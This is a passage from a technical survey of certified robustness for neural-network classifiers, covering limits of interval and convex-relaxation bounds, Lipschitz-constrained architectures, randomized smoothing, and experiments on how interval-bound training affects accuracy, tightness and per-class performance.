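Considering several layers together does not solve the problem in general. If a method considers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, however large, one can add layers that copy their input until no group of layers spans both the bent line and the part that uses it. The same limit applies to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. Mao, Zhang and Vechev checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

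The function in their counterexample falls linearly from 3 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, stays at 1 until x = 0.5, and rises linearly to 3 at x = 1. Because it is convex, another network can compute it with exact bounds even under DeepPoly. The theorem shows that every convex relaxation fails to give exact bounds for some networks, which is a much weaker claim than that it fails for every network computing some function.

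Mao, Zhang and Vechev give two ways to restore exact bounds. One is to add neurons that clip the output at its true minimum and maximum over a given input region. On a single region, this clip also gives exact bounds under IBP, as the clipped network for max(x, y) showed. They say that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve this, citing the theorem on max(x, y), but that theorem covers networks that must have exact bounds on every box, while their clip works for one region at a time. Multi-neuron relaxations have an advantage on max(x, y) when one network has to be exact on all boxes. Clipping is circular as a verification method because it needs the exact bounds in advance, and they acknowledge that it is impractical.

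The other remedy is to split the input region until the image of each piece is a convex polytope at every layer. In the counterexample, one cut at x = 0 is enough, because it divides the bent line into two straight ones. A verifier that splits until every ReLU is stable also has to cut at x = 0.5. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that, with these stopping rules, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation in the worst case, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Each piece takes more computation, so the total time may not fall.

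### Simplicity and smoothness

These theorems rule out exact bounds for some simple functions. Both |x| and max(x, y) are convex, have a single crease, and never change by more than the largest change to any one input. IBP cannot bound |x| exactly because the function decreases and then increases. Single-neuron relaxations cannot bound max(x, y) exactly because the effect of each input depends on the other. However, IBP can exactly bound a rising staircase function with a thousand nearly vertical steps.

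IBP can even certify a steep network at larger radii than a gentle one. In the three-point problem, it certifies the middle point at radii below 0.5 for the gentle function 1 − |x|, written with two ReLUs, and at radii below 0.995 for the network with ramps of slope 50. The approximation theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev also relies on steep steps. With one input, each bump in their construction falls from 1 to 0 within a quarter of a grid cell, however gently the target function varies.

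The sizes of the networks are better evidence of a preference for simple functions. The grid in the approximation theorem must be fine enough that the function changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. A function that varies twice as fast needs twice as many cells along every input dimension, and the number of possible bumps grows accordingly. The one-hidden-layer theorem limits the number of alternations directly. However, the grid counts only show how many neurons are sufficient, and some rapidly changing functions need very few, such as a clipped ramp, which can be built from two ReLUs whatever its slope.

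Whether steepness matters also depends on the certification method. When the sign of a single output determines the class, the radius of a Lipschitz certificate is the output's absolute value divided by the Lipschitz constant. At the middle of the three points, the true Lipschitz constants give a radius of 1 for 1 − |x| and 0.5/50 = 0.01 for the network with steep ramps, the reverse of their order under IBP.

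## Theorems on Lipschitz-bounded networks

A Lipschitz certificate requires a network's output to change slowly as its input changes, and the developer to prove that it does. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so the proof usually bounds it by the product of the layers' constants. Accuracy could suffer because slowly changing functions make poor classifiers, or because accurate ones exist but no network computes them with a small enough product.

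### Separated classes

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant does not limit the shape of its decision boundary. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that if a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing its scores by L gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions. The division also shrinks the margins, so the important question is how large the certificates can be.

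Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, answer this for separated classes. Suppose examples from different classes always lie at least 2r apart. Let d₊(x) and d₋(x) be the distances from x to the nearest member of the positive and the negative class. Up to a scaling factor, their function is

f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / 2.

Moving x changes each distance by at most the size of the move, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At a positive example, d₊ is 0 and d₋ is at least 2r, so f is at least r. Similarly, f is at most −r at a negative example. f therefore classifies every example correctly with a certified radius of at least r, in whichever norm defines the distances. For the three points −2, 0 and 2 of the previous section, f(x) = 1 − |x| between −2 and 2.

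Yang and colleagues also measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A 1-Lipschitz function can therefore certify every training image at a radius of 0.106, while benchmarks usually use a radius of 0.031 (8/255). The smallest gap in the four datasets was 0.094, in a dataset of photographed house numbers after the removal of three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, and half of that gap is still more than 0.031.

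### Finite data, noisy labels and the training loss

Computing f requires the distance to every possible member of each class. A developer who computes f from a training set gets a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. Its certificates are valid, but it may mislabel images. Yang and colleagues found that no test image lies close to a training image of another class, but a test image can lie even further from the training images of its own class.

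A Lipschitz limit does little to solve this problem. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on images with random labels, so such networks can memorise noise. They also studied the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. They prove that it is finite for 1-Lipschitz classifiers that abstain when the output is smaller than a margin m, however large the network is. But for n inputs it is at least proportional to (1/m)ⁿ, which for images is far larger than any training set could be.

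Prach and Lampert (2024) conclude in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of data matters a great deal. According to Brau and colleagues, their measurements on CIFAR-10 imply that doubling the training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%.

Wrong labels and overlapping classes reduce certified radii. If two images at distance s have different labels and a network fits both, at least one of them has a certified radius of s/2 or less. A single mislabelled image can therefore reduce the certified radii of its neighbours unless the network predicts something other than the incorrect label. Where the same input can belong to either class, no classifier is always right, but a 1-Lipschitz function can still make the same decisions as the best possible classifier.

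The training loss can also reduce accuracy. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the class scores of correctly classified examples move further apart, but a 1-Lipschitz network limits how far apart they can get. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks with different Lipschitz limits and found that the predicted probabilities matched the observed accuracy best at a limit of about 32. A network with a limit of 1 was much less accurate. Dividing the scores of the network with a limit of 32 by 32 would give a 1-Lipschitz network with exactly the same accuracy, but training with the unscaled loss did not produce it.

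Béthune and colleagues correct for this with a temperature, a number that multiplies the scores inside the loss. A high temperature favours accuracy and a low one favours large certificates. In one of their examples, each class has a large cluster with 90% of the data and a small one with 10%. At low temperatures, the trained network treated the small clusters as noise. They prove that, at the extreme, the classifier with the largest average certificate can be wrong on nearly half of all inputs, even when the classes do not overlap. Their average counts the certificate of a misclassified example as negative. A developer who maximises smoothness may therefore lose the rare cases, although smooth functions can classify separated data perfectly.

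### Proving the limit layer by layer

The simplest way to guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ2 norm is to keep the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1. The two weight matrices of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) must each be divided by √2 to meet this limit, and the network then computes |x|/2 instead of |x|. This halves the function's slope and the certified radius of a classifier built on it.

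*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that no ReLU network whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 computes |x| exactly, whatever its depth. The proof follows the gradient of the output with respect to the input backwards through the network. Each matrix can preserve or reduce the gradient's length but never increase it, and a ReLU that is off sets one component to zero. The slope of |x| has size 1 everywhere except at zero, so the gradient cannot lose any length. Every ReLU that affects the output must therefore stay on for practically all inputs, which would make the network linear, and |x| is not linear.

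The loss also showed up in training. Anil and colleagues trained norm-constrained networks to approximate high-dimensional cones with slope 1, using an objective whose best possible value is 1. In 128 dimensions, ReLU networks reached 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven. They also trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits with its Lipschitz constant capped at 10, and observed a constant closer to 8.

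### Sorting and residual layers

Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. With groups of two, known as MaxMin, the network can compute |x| in three steps:

- the first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2
- sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2
- the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|

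Both matrices have spectral norm 1, so the layer-by-layer bound is exact. On the cones with 128 inputs, MaxMin networks reached 0.87 with three layers and 0.95 with seven. Networks that sorted the whole layer reached 1.00 with three layers.

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. A linear layer can match such a function at any two points. Sorting gives the maximum and minimum of two networks' outputs, and enough maxima and minima combine these two-point fits into a close approximation everywhere. The theorem requires a limit on the sum of absolute weights in each row of a matrix, but practitioners usually limit the spectral norm instead because it makes networks easier to train. The proof does not extend to the spectral norm, because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce one of norm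 √2.

ReLU networks can recover the lost slope through skip connections, also called residual connections. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. With a single input and a single neuron, turning the ReLU on changes the slope from 1 to 1 − τW², which is never below −1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and the same holds in higher dimensions. Setting W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2 gives x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Apart from the sign, this is the rewritten absolute-value network from the first section, where the Lipschitz bound was 3. The rule for these residual layers gives the exact value of 1.

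With two inputs, a layer of this form can output their maximum and minimum, just as MaxMin does. Murari and colleagues use this to prove that residual ReLU networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Their first theorem leaves the norm of the initial linear map unlimited, so the layers alone do not certify the network. Existing residual architectures do limit that norm, so the theorem does not show that they can approximate all of these functions. The second theorem covers a new architecture that is 1-Lipschitz by construction and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. For functions with several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove approximation only by networks that may exceed the Lipschitz limit.

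For classification, a developer can work around the restriction to one output by training one network per class, with minus the distance to that class as the target. If the classes are 2r apart, the correct class's score is at least 2r higher than any other. A perturbation of size r changes each score by at most r, so the prediction is certified up to r.

### Plain ReLU networks in the limit

Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, showed that ReLU networks with spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, with any number of outputs, without sorting or residual connections. The approximation can be made as accurate as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Goujon checked the proof in Lean. As with the interval bounds of the previous section, these networks cannot represent |x| exactly but can approximate it arbitrarily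 closely.

The building block caps the input along one direction. A matrix rotates that direction onto a coordinate axis, one ReLU clips the coordinate, and another matrix rotates everything back. Biases keep the ReLUs on the other coordinates active, so those coordinates aren't clipped. Long chains of these clips can approximate maps that turn the difference between two points by an angle, but the difference must then shrink by at least the cosine of that angle.

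Goujon moves the pair (x, 0) to (0, f(x)), a turn of 90 degrees. Turning in a single step would shrink the output to zero, since cos 90° = 0. Dividing the turn into J equal steps keeps a fraction cos(90°/J)ᴶ of the output. Two steps keep 0.5, the same as the rescaled network for |x|, while ten keep 0.88 and a hundred keep 0.99. Each step may need many layers, and the theorem puts no limit on depth or width. It also does not show whether training can find such networks, so it is compatible with the poor results that Anil and colleagues obtained at three and seven layers.

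The same construction works with MaxMin because sorting a value against a constant clips it. This answers Anil and colleagues' open question of whether sorting networks with limited spectral norms can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

A sharper bound is an alternative to extra depth. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tent-shaped function, ½ − |x − ½|. For inputs in [0, 1], applying it repeatedly gives the same result as applying it once, so the true Lipschitz constant remains 1. The product of spectral norms is 2 for one copy and 2ᵐ for m copies. The paper's bound uses the fact that two neurons with exactly opposite inputs are never active together, and it gives 1 in both cases.

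Shi and colleagues prove that, with this bound and a fixed width, ReLU networks of depth D can approximate sufficiently smooth functions of d variables with an error of about D^(−s/d), where s measures smoothness. The best fixed-width constructions without a limit on the norms reach about D^(−2s/d). The certifiable network therefore needs roughly the square of the unbounded network's depth to reach the same error. Smoother functions need less depth with or without the bound.

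### Small changes to every input

Robustness in the ℓ∞ norm is harder to prove layer by layer. A weight matrix is 1-Lipschitz in this norm if the absolute values of the weights in each row add up to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, study networks that combine such matrices with activations that act on each neuron separately and never magnify a change. They test these networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1.

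Take the logical OR of d inputs, and consider the all-zero input together with the d inputs that contain a single 1. Any two of these are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so some 1-Lipschitz function certifies all of them at a radius of ½. To see what the network can do, start from the all-zero input, switch on each of the d inputs separately, and add up the resulting changes in one neuron:

- In the first layer the total is at most the sum of the neuron's absolute weights, which is at most 1.
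- The activation cannot increase this total.
- A neuron in the next layer combines such totals with absolute weights that again add up to at most 1, so its own total is also at most 1.

Applying this argument repeatedly bounds the total change in the output by 1, so at least one of the d switches changes the output by no more than 1/d. That switch must also flip the output's sign, so the output is within 1/(2d) of zero either before or after it. The certified radius at that point is therefore at most 1/(2d). For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, this limit is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5.

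Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1. The limit holds at any depth, even with a gradient-preserving activation such as |x|. A ReLU network can compute the maximum of the inputs exactly, and rescaling it to satisfy the row limits leaves its decision boundary unchanged. The rescaled network is truly robust up to ½ on the OR data, but its Lipschitz certificate cannot exceed 1/(2d).

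The maximum is the continuous version of OR, and networks that can compute it directly avoid the limit. MaxMin compares only two values at a time, so a MaxMin network needs many layers to compute the maximum of many inputs. With 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and nine or fewer layers, its estimate of the maximum is off by at least ¼ for some inputs. Some Boolean functions require a MaxMin network whose depth is proportional to the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier MaxMin networks had at most four layers because deeper ones were hard to train. By contrast, two layers of neurons that compute the ℓ∞ distance between their input and a stored vector can represent any Boolean function.

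### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids layer-by-layer bounds altogether. It takes any classifier, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, and returns the class that wins most often. Let p(x) be the probability that the original classifier chooses a given class under this noise, and let Φ⁻¹ be the probit transform, which converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is always 1/σ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, whatever the original classifier is. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

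(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 1.28σ. The developer can use any architecture, but the deployed classifier is the smoothed one, and smoothing changes its decisions. Suppose the original classifier labels the three points −2, 0 and 2 perfectly, with the positive class between −1 and 1. Smoothing has this effect at 0:

| Noise σ | Probability of the positive class at 0 | Certified radius at 0 |
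|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none: the prediction is wrong |

As σ grows, the positive region shrinks, and by σ = 1.5 it has vanished. A single flat boundary would not move, because noise added to a point on it lands on either side equally often. Smoothing therefore shrinks small enclosed regions, especially in high dimensions. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, so a class that occupies a ball of radius R is no longer the most common prediction even at the ball's centre once σ exceeds roughly R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, that is R/55. Regions that extend far in most directions shrink much less.

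The guarantee is also statistical, because the program estimates the probabilities by sampling. Zhang and colleagues mention 100,000 noisy copies per image as typical. Even if every copy gets the same label, the program can only conclude, with a one in a thousand chance of error, that the label's probability exceeds about 0.99993. This caps the certified radius at 3.8σ.

Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that, for inputs of dimension d, smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates beyond a radius proportional to 1/√d. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If the winning class has a probability of 0.99, certifying a radius of that length requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, on pixels that range only from 0 to 1.

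## Experiments: what training on interval bounds does to a network

A developer who needs a certificate can only use networks that training finds, and these may be very different from the ones in the theorems. In 2023, Mao and colleagues studied how training on interval bounds affects a network. They revised the paper in 2026 and checked its proofs in Lean. Their theorems mostly cover linear networks, which have no ReLUs, and their experiments test whether the predictions also hold for ReLU networks.

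### Propagation tightness

Propagation tightness is the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when the bounds are very loose. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and an input box of radius δ, each output has the tightness

|W_L ⋯ W₁|δ / (|W_L| ⋯ |W₁|δ).

Suppose both layers of a small network use the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first layer turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), and the second turns that into (2x, 2y). The product W₂W₁ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so each output actually varies by 2δ. Both rows of |W₂||W₁| are (2, 2), so IBP computes 4δ, and the tightness is 0.5. A network that doubled each input directly would compute the same function with a tightness of 1.

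Here IBP misses the cancellation between two paths from y to the first output, one through each hidden neuron, with weights of +1 and −1. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network if and only if, for every input and output, no two paths between them have opposite signs. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, and so do some others.

The condition is strict when no weight is zero. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, the path from an input to an output through any one hidden neuron has the sign of the neuron's incoming weight times the sign of its outgoing weight. All other paths from that input to that output must have the same sign, so this neuron determines whether each input raises or lowers each output. Reversing the signs of all 2d of its weights changes none of the path signs, which leaves 2d − 1 free choices for d² signs. With ten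 inputs and ten outputs, the designer can freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs. If two pixels both raise the score for "cat", they must either both raise or both lower the score for "dog".

Zero weights can prevent cancellation without restricting the signs of the second layer's weights. If the first layer copies each input to its own neuron, only one path connects each input to each output, so nothing can cancel. Copying requires at least as many hidden neurons as inputs, which is one reason to expect wide networks to do better.

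The tightness of a ReLU network's interval bounds varies with the input, because different inputs turn on different neurons. Mao and colleagues estimate it by keeping only the neurons that are on at the given input and treating what remains as a linear network. On a small network for handwritten digits, the estimate differed from the exact value by an average of at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1.

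### Depth and width

Before training, the weights are random and the bounds are very loose. In a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons, the true effect of an input on an output is a sum of n terms with random signs, and its size typically grows like √n. IBP adds the sizes of the terms, which gives a sum that grows like n. The tightness is therefore about 1.25/√n, or 0.056 for 500 neurons. Every further pair of layers multiplies the tightness by a similar factor, so with six layers of at least 500 neurons it is at most 0.0002. Starting with smaller weights does not help, because scaling the weights changes the true box and the IBP box by the same factor.

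Training on the interval loss then has to tighten the bounds. Mao and colleagues split this loss into the ordinary loss and the extra loss that the intervals add. For linear networks, they prove that a small gradient descent step on the extra loss never lowers the tightness, to a first approximation. The theorem assumes that all input–output pairs are equally tight, and that changing the weights affects IBP's radii proportionally much more than the true radii. It doesn't cover the effect of the ordinary loss, which may loosen the bounds.

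Mao and colleagues' main test of depth used CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. They trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on the interval loss and measured certified accuracy as the share of training images that IBP certified. Using training images shows how well a network fits the data, separately from how well it generalises. Certified accuracy peaked at 7 layers and then fell, although deeper networks should fit better. Tightness fell up to 7 layers and then rose. They conclude that very deep networks start with bounds so loose that training has to constrain the weights more heavily, which worsens the fit. Deep networks can also be hard to train for reasons unrelated to bounds, and this experiment does not rule those out.

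Mao and colleagues varied the width of the 7-layer network from half to 16 times the standard size. As width increased, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness gradually fell. On test images, they compared networks of standard and increased width across three datasets and three training methods. The wider network had higher certified accuracy in every case but one, IBP at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.2 points lower. Most gains were below one point, but a fully connected network for handwritten digits went from 67.7% to 79.9% when each layer grew from 100 to 400 neurons.

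A theorem offers one explanation, which is that a narrow layer can loosen the bounds even when it preserves the data perfectly. Suppose the data have many input values but vary along only k directions. A linear network can compress each data point into k neurons and reconstruct it perfectly, but a box around the point comes back larger. For randomly chosen directions and a very large number of inputs, the smallest box around the reconstruction is about 0.8√k times as wide as the original, and IBP's box is about 0.64k times as wide. With k = 100, these factors are 8 and 64. If the layer has a neuron for every input, the network can copy the inputs and the box does not grow.

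### What tighter bounds cost

Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on one 4-layer network for CIFAR-10. COLT trains on zonotope bounds and uses no intervals, while SABR and IBP-R use weakened versions of the interval loss. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Tightness, 8/255 |
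|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81.2% | – | 0.001 | 69.3% | – | 0.007 |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

At both radii, the methods with tighter bounds have lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, IBP's boxes are about a thousand times wider than necessary for the adversarially trained network. They are only 25% wider than necessary for the IBP-trained network, but that network misclassifies 18 more images in every hundred.

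Dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that the verifier can prove robust. At 2/255 this share is between 76% and 81% for all four methods with certificates, so IBP has the lowest certified accuracy almost entirely because it classifies fewer images correctly. At 8/255 the share is 52% for COLT and 73% for IBP, so the IBP network's tighter bounds make up for its poor clean accuracy.

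These methods differ in more than tightness, so we cannot conclude from the table alone that tightness causes the loss of accuracy. A more controlled experiment varied only the size of the box that SABR passes through the network. At 2/255, shrinking the box from the full region improved both clean and certified accuracy until the box had 40% of the full radius and tightness fell below 0.5. With even smaller boxes, the networks became too hard to certify. In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues varied both the robustness radius and the relative size of the box. Tightness depended mainly on the absolute size of the box and much less on the robustness radius.

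Whether tighter bounds improve certified accuracy still depends on the radius. Mao and colleagues trained a 3-layer network, small enough for a complete verifier to handle well, at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. Interval training raised tightness to 0.98 at the largest radii, while adversarial training barely changed it. At radii up to about 0.005 (1.3/255), the constraints imposed by interval training lowered both certified and clean accuracy. From about 0.01 upwards, the gain in certifiability was large enough to raise certified accuracy.

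The loss of accuracy is at least as clear on the larger 7-layer network that most researchers use. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods with the same code and more careful tuning. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave a clean accuracy of 91.3%. At 2/255, adversarial training gave 88.7% and IBP 67.5%. At 8/255, the figures were 78.7% and 48.5%. Imperfect tuning accounts for part of the loss, since Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, got better results from IBP by searching a wider range of settings.

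### Weakening the interval loss

Since 2022, the leading methods have used interval bounds only in part:

- SABR (2022) searches for a damaging perturbation, and applies IBP to a small box around it instead of the whole region.
- IBP-R (2022) trains on adversarial examples and adds the interval bounds as a mild penalty.
- MTL-IBP (2023) takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the full interval loss.

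The best settings in CTBench show that little interval loss is needed at a small radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's box had 15% of the full radius, and MTL-IBP gave the interval loss a weight of 1%. At 8/255, SABR's box had 70% of the full radius and MTL-IBP's weight was 50%.

Unlike the full interval loss, these training losses can fall below the true worst-case loss, so they are not sound. SABR's loss covers only a small part of the region, and the worst perturbation may lie outside that part. MTL-IBP averages the interval loss with an adversarial loss, which can bring the average below the true worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, even on the training images.

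Unsound training does not make the final certificate invalid. After training, the developer fixes the weights and runs a sound verifier on the full region around each test image. The proof depends only on the weights and the verifier, so it is valid however the weights were found. At worst, unsound training produces a network that the verifier fails to certify.

In practice, the developer needs a stronger verifier. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with IBP alone and then with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

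| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified by IBP alone | Certified with MN-BaB | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 12.1% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

IBP can certify almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network, although that network has the highest certified accuracy of the three. Some training on intervals is still important. When networks were trained only on adversarial examples, MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images within the time limit. The 1% weight in MTL-IBP does not explain the whole difference, because its training also used an initialization and an early penalty designed to keep interval bounds from becoming too wide.

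Mao, Balauca and Vechev also compared tightness with certified accuracy across six certified training methods. At the smaller radii, 0.1 for handwritten digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, methods with higher certified accuracy consistently had lower tightness, and the best had a tightness close to zero. At 0.3 and 8/255, all the networks were much tighter and this pattern did not hold. Networks of similar tightness differed widely in certified accuracy, and the loosest was not always the best. One likely reason is that larger regions contain more unstable neurons, so a branch-and-bound verifier has more cases to check and relies more on its bounds.

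Newer methods still combine an adversarial loss with an interval loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced one such method, AD-CERT, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It first trains a "teacher" network on adversarial examples. It then trains a second network to give the same class probabilities for a perturbed image as the teacher gives for the clean one, while also minimising the interval loss. Melis and colleagues reached state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks, which they attribute to the teacher's probabilities carrying more information than a single correct label.

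### Whether the trained networks are simple

One way to define "simple" is by how many bends the function has near an input. Unstable neurons create these bends. To estimate how many neurons are unstable, Mao, Balauca and Vechev added random noise to each image 50 times and counted the neurons that switched on or off. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable neurons as a network trained with EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. Ordinary training produced the most. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 1.0% of neurons switched in the IBP-trained network and 1.5% in the MTL-IBP network.

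In this sense, interval training produces simple functions, at least close to the data. But as with tightness, removing more bends is not always better. The MTL-IBP network has about 50% more unstable neurons than the IBP-trained one, and its clean and certified accuracy are both higher.

In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) removed bends directly from adversarially trained networks. They replaced selected unstable ReLUs with linear functions with learnable slopes and offsets, then continued adversarial training. Certified robustness improved without any certified training. This is better evidence that fewer bends help certification than a comparison of training methods, because those methods differ in many ways at once.

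Han and Kim also present a lemma that replacing unstable ReLUs with lines of slope 1 or less never increases the network's local Lipschitz constant, meaning its constant over inputs near a given one. As stated, the lemma is false for the true constant. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1, but replacing both ReLUs with the identity gives x − (−x) = 2x, which has slope 2. The replacement removes the approximation error from the bounds but can make the function itself steeper.

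"Simple" could also mean that the network uses few neurons. Earlier researchers had found that IBP training switches many neurons off, and they regarded this as wasted capacity. CTBench measured the share of neurons that are on for clean images, which was 43% for handwritten digits after ordinary training. MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP at a radius of 0.1 and fewer at 0.3, but it had higher clean and certified accuracy at both. The number of active neurons is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy a network has lost.

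"Simple" could also mean that the weights are small. Tightness doesn't measure this, because multiplying all the weights by ten leaves it unchanged. CTBench provides some indirect evidence from IBP training with an added penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a very small penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.5% to 56.0%, and one five times larger lowered it to 54.1%. At 8/255, the one penalty tested lowered it from 35.3% to 34.4%. Pushing the weights further towards zero helped little, if at all.

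The sign condition limits how inputs can combine to affect several outputs, so it does not fit any of these meanings. The network that doubles its two inputs by adding and subtracting them violates the condition, even though it computes a very simple function.

### Whether they are smooth

If "smooth" means that small changes to the input rarely alter the prediction, attacks test smoothness directly. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CTBench found that the adversarially trained network still classified 35.9% of test images correctly under attack, and the IBP-trained network 35.5%. The adversarially trained network had much higher clean accuracy, so the attack overturned a larger share of its correct predictions, 54% compared with 27% for the IBP-trained network. At 2/255, the shares were 18% and 17%.

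Interval training therefore seems to give more stable predictions at the larger radius. Part of the difference may arise because the IBP-trained network classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly, and these may be the easy ones, which any network would classify robustly. A fair test would compare the two networks on images that both classify correctly.

This kind of smoothness does not require tight bounds. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 keeps 82% of its correct predictions under attack. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, adversarial training at that radius gave a tightness of 0.001, although on a smaller network.

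Stability also does not extend to every change that preserves an image's content. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested their networks on kinds of image corruption absent from training. Certified training gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on images with blur, noise or coarse pixels, but no improvement when brightness changed and lower accuracy when contrast changed. A brightness shift changes every pixel by a similar amount and is easy for people to ignore, but it can take the image far outside the radius used in training.

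### Which images lose out

Networks trained with different certified training methods often fail on the same images. For each CIFAR-10 test image, CTBench counted how many of six networks, each trained with a different method, were provably robust and correct. For perturbations of up to 2/255, all six failed on 2,350 of the 10,000 images and all six succeeded on 4,311. If the networks had failed independently, the expected numbers would be 35 and 507. At 8/255, all six failed on 5,206 images. On handwritten digits, networks with five and seven layers also failed on many of the same images.

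Mao, Balauca and Vechev suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty. Independent errors are a weak baseline, since ordinary classifiers also tend to make mistakes on the same blurred or unusual images. Still, the counts show that switching from one of these methods to another would help with few of the hard images.

With related methods, accuracy differs widely between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that adversarial training seems to widen existing gaps in accuracy, partly because some classes share features and are easy to confuse. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of such gaps, reports that robust accuracy after adversarial training can vary by more than 30 percentage points between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found the same pattern with randomized smoothing, which, unlike adversarial training, provides certificates.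 On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs had high error rates with and without perturbations, while cars and ships had low ones.

These results make it plausible that interval training also harms some classes more than others. The sign condition is another reason to suspect this, because it restricts how a network can use one feature to separate two classes and another to group them. But none of these three papers tests interval training, and an average certified accuracy doesn't show how large the gap between classes is.

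### Changes that alter the true label

A network can also be too stable, giving the same answer even when a perturbation changes what an image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such perturbations in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where some certificates cover a radius of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that radius, a black pixel can become 0.4 and a white pixel 0.6, so little of the original contrast has to remain.

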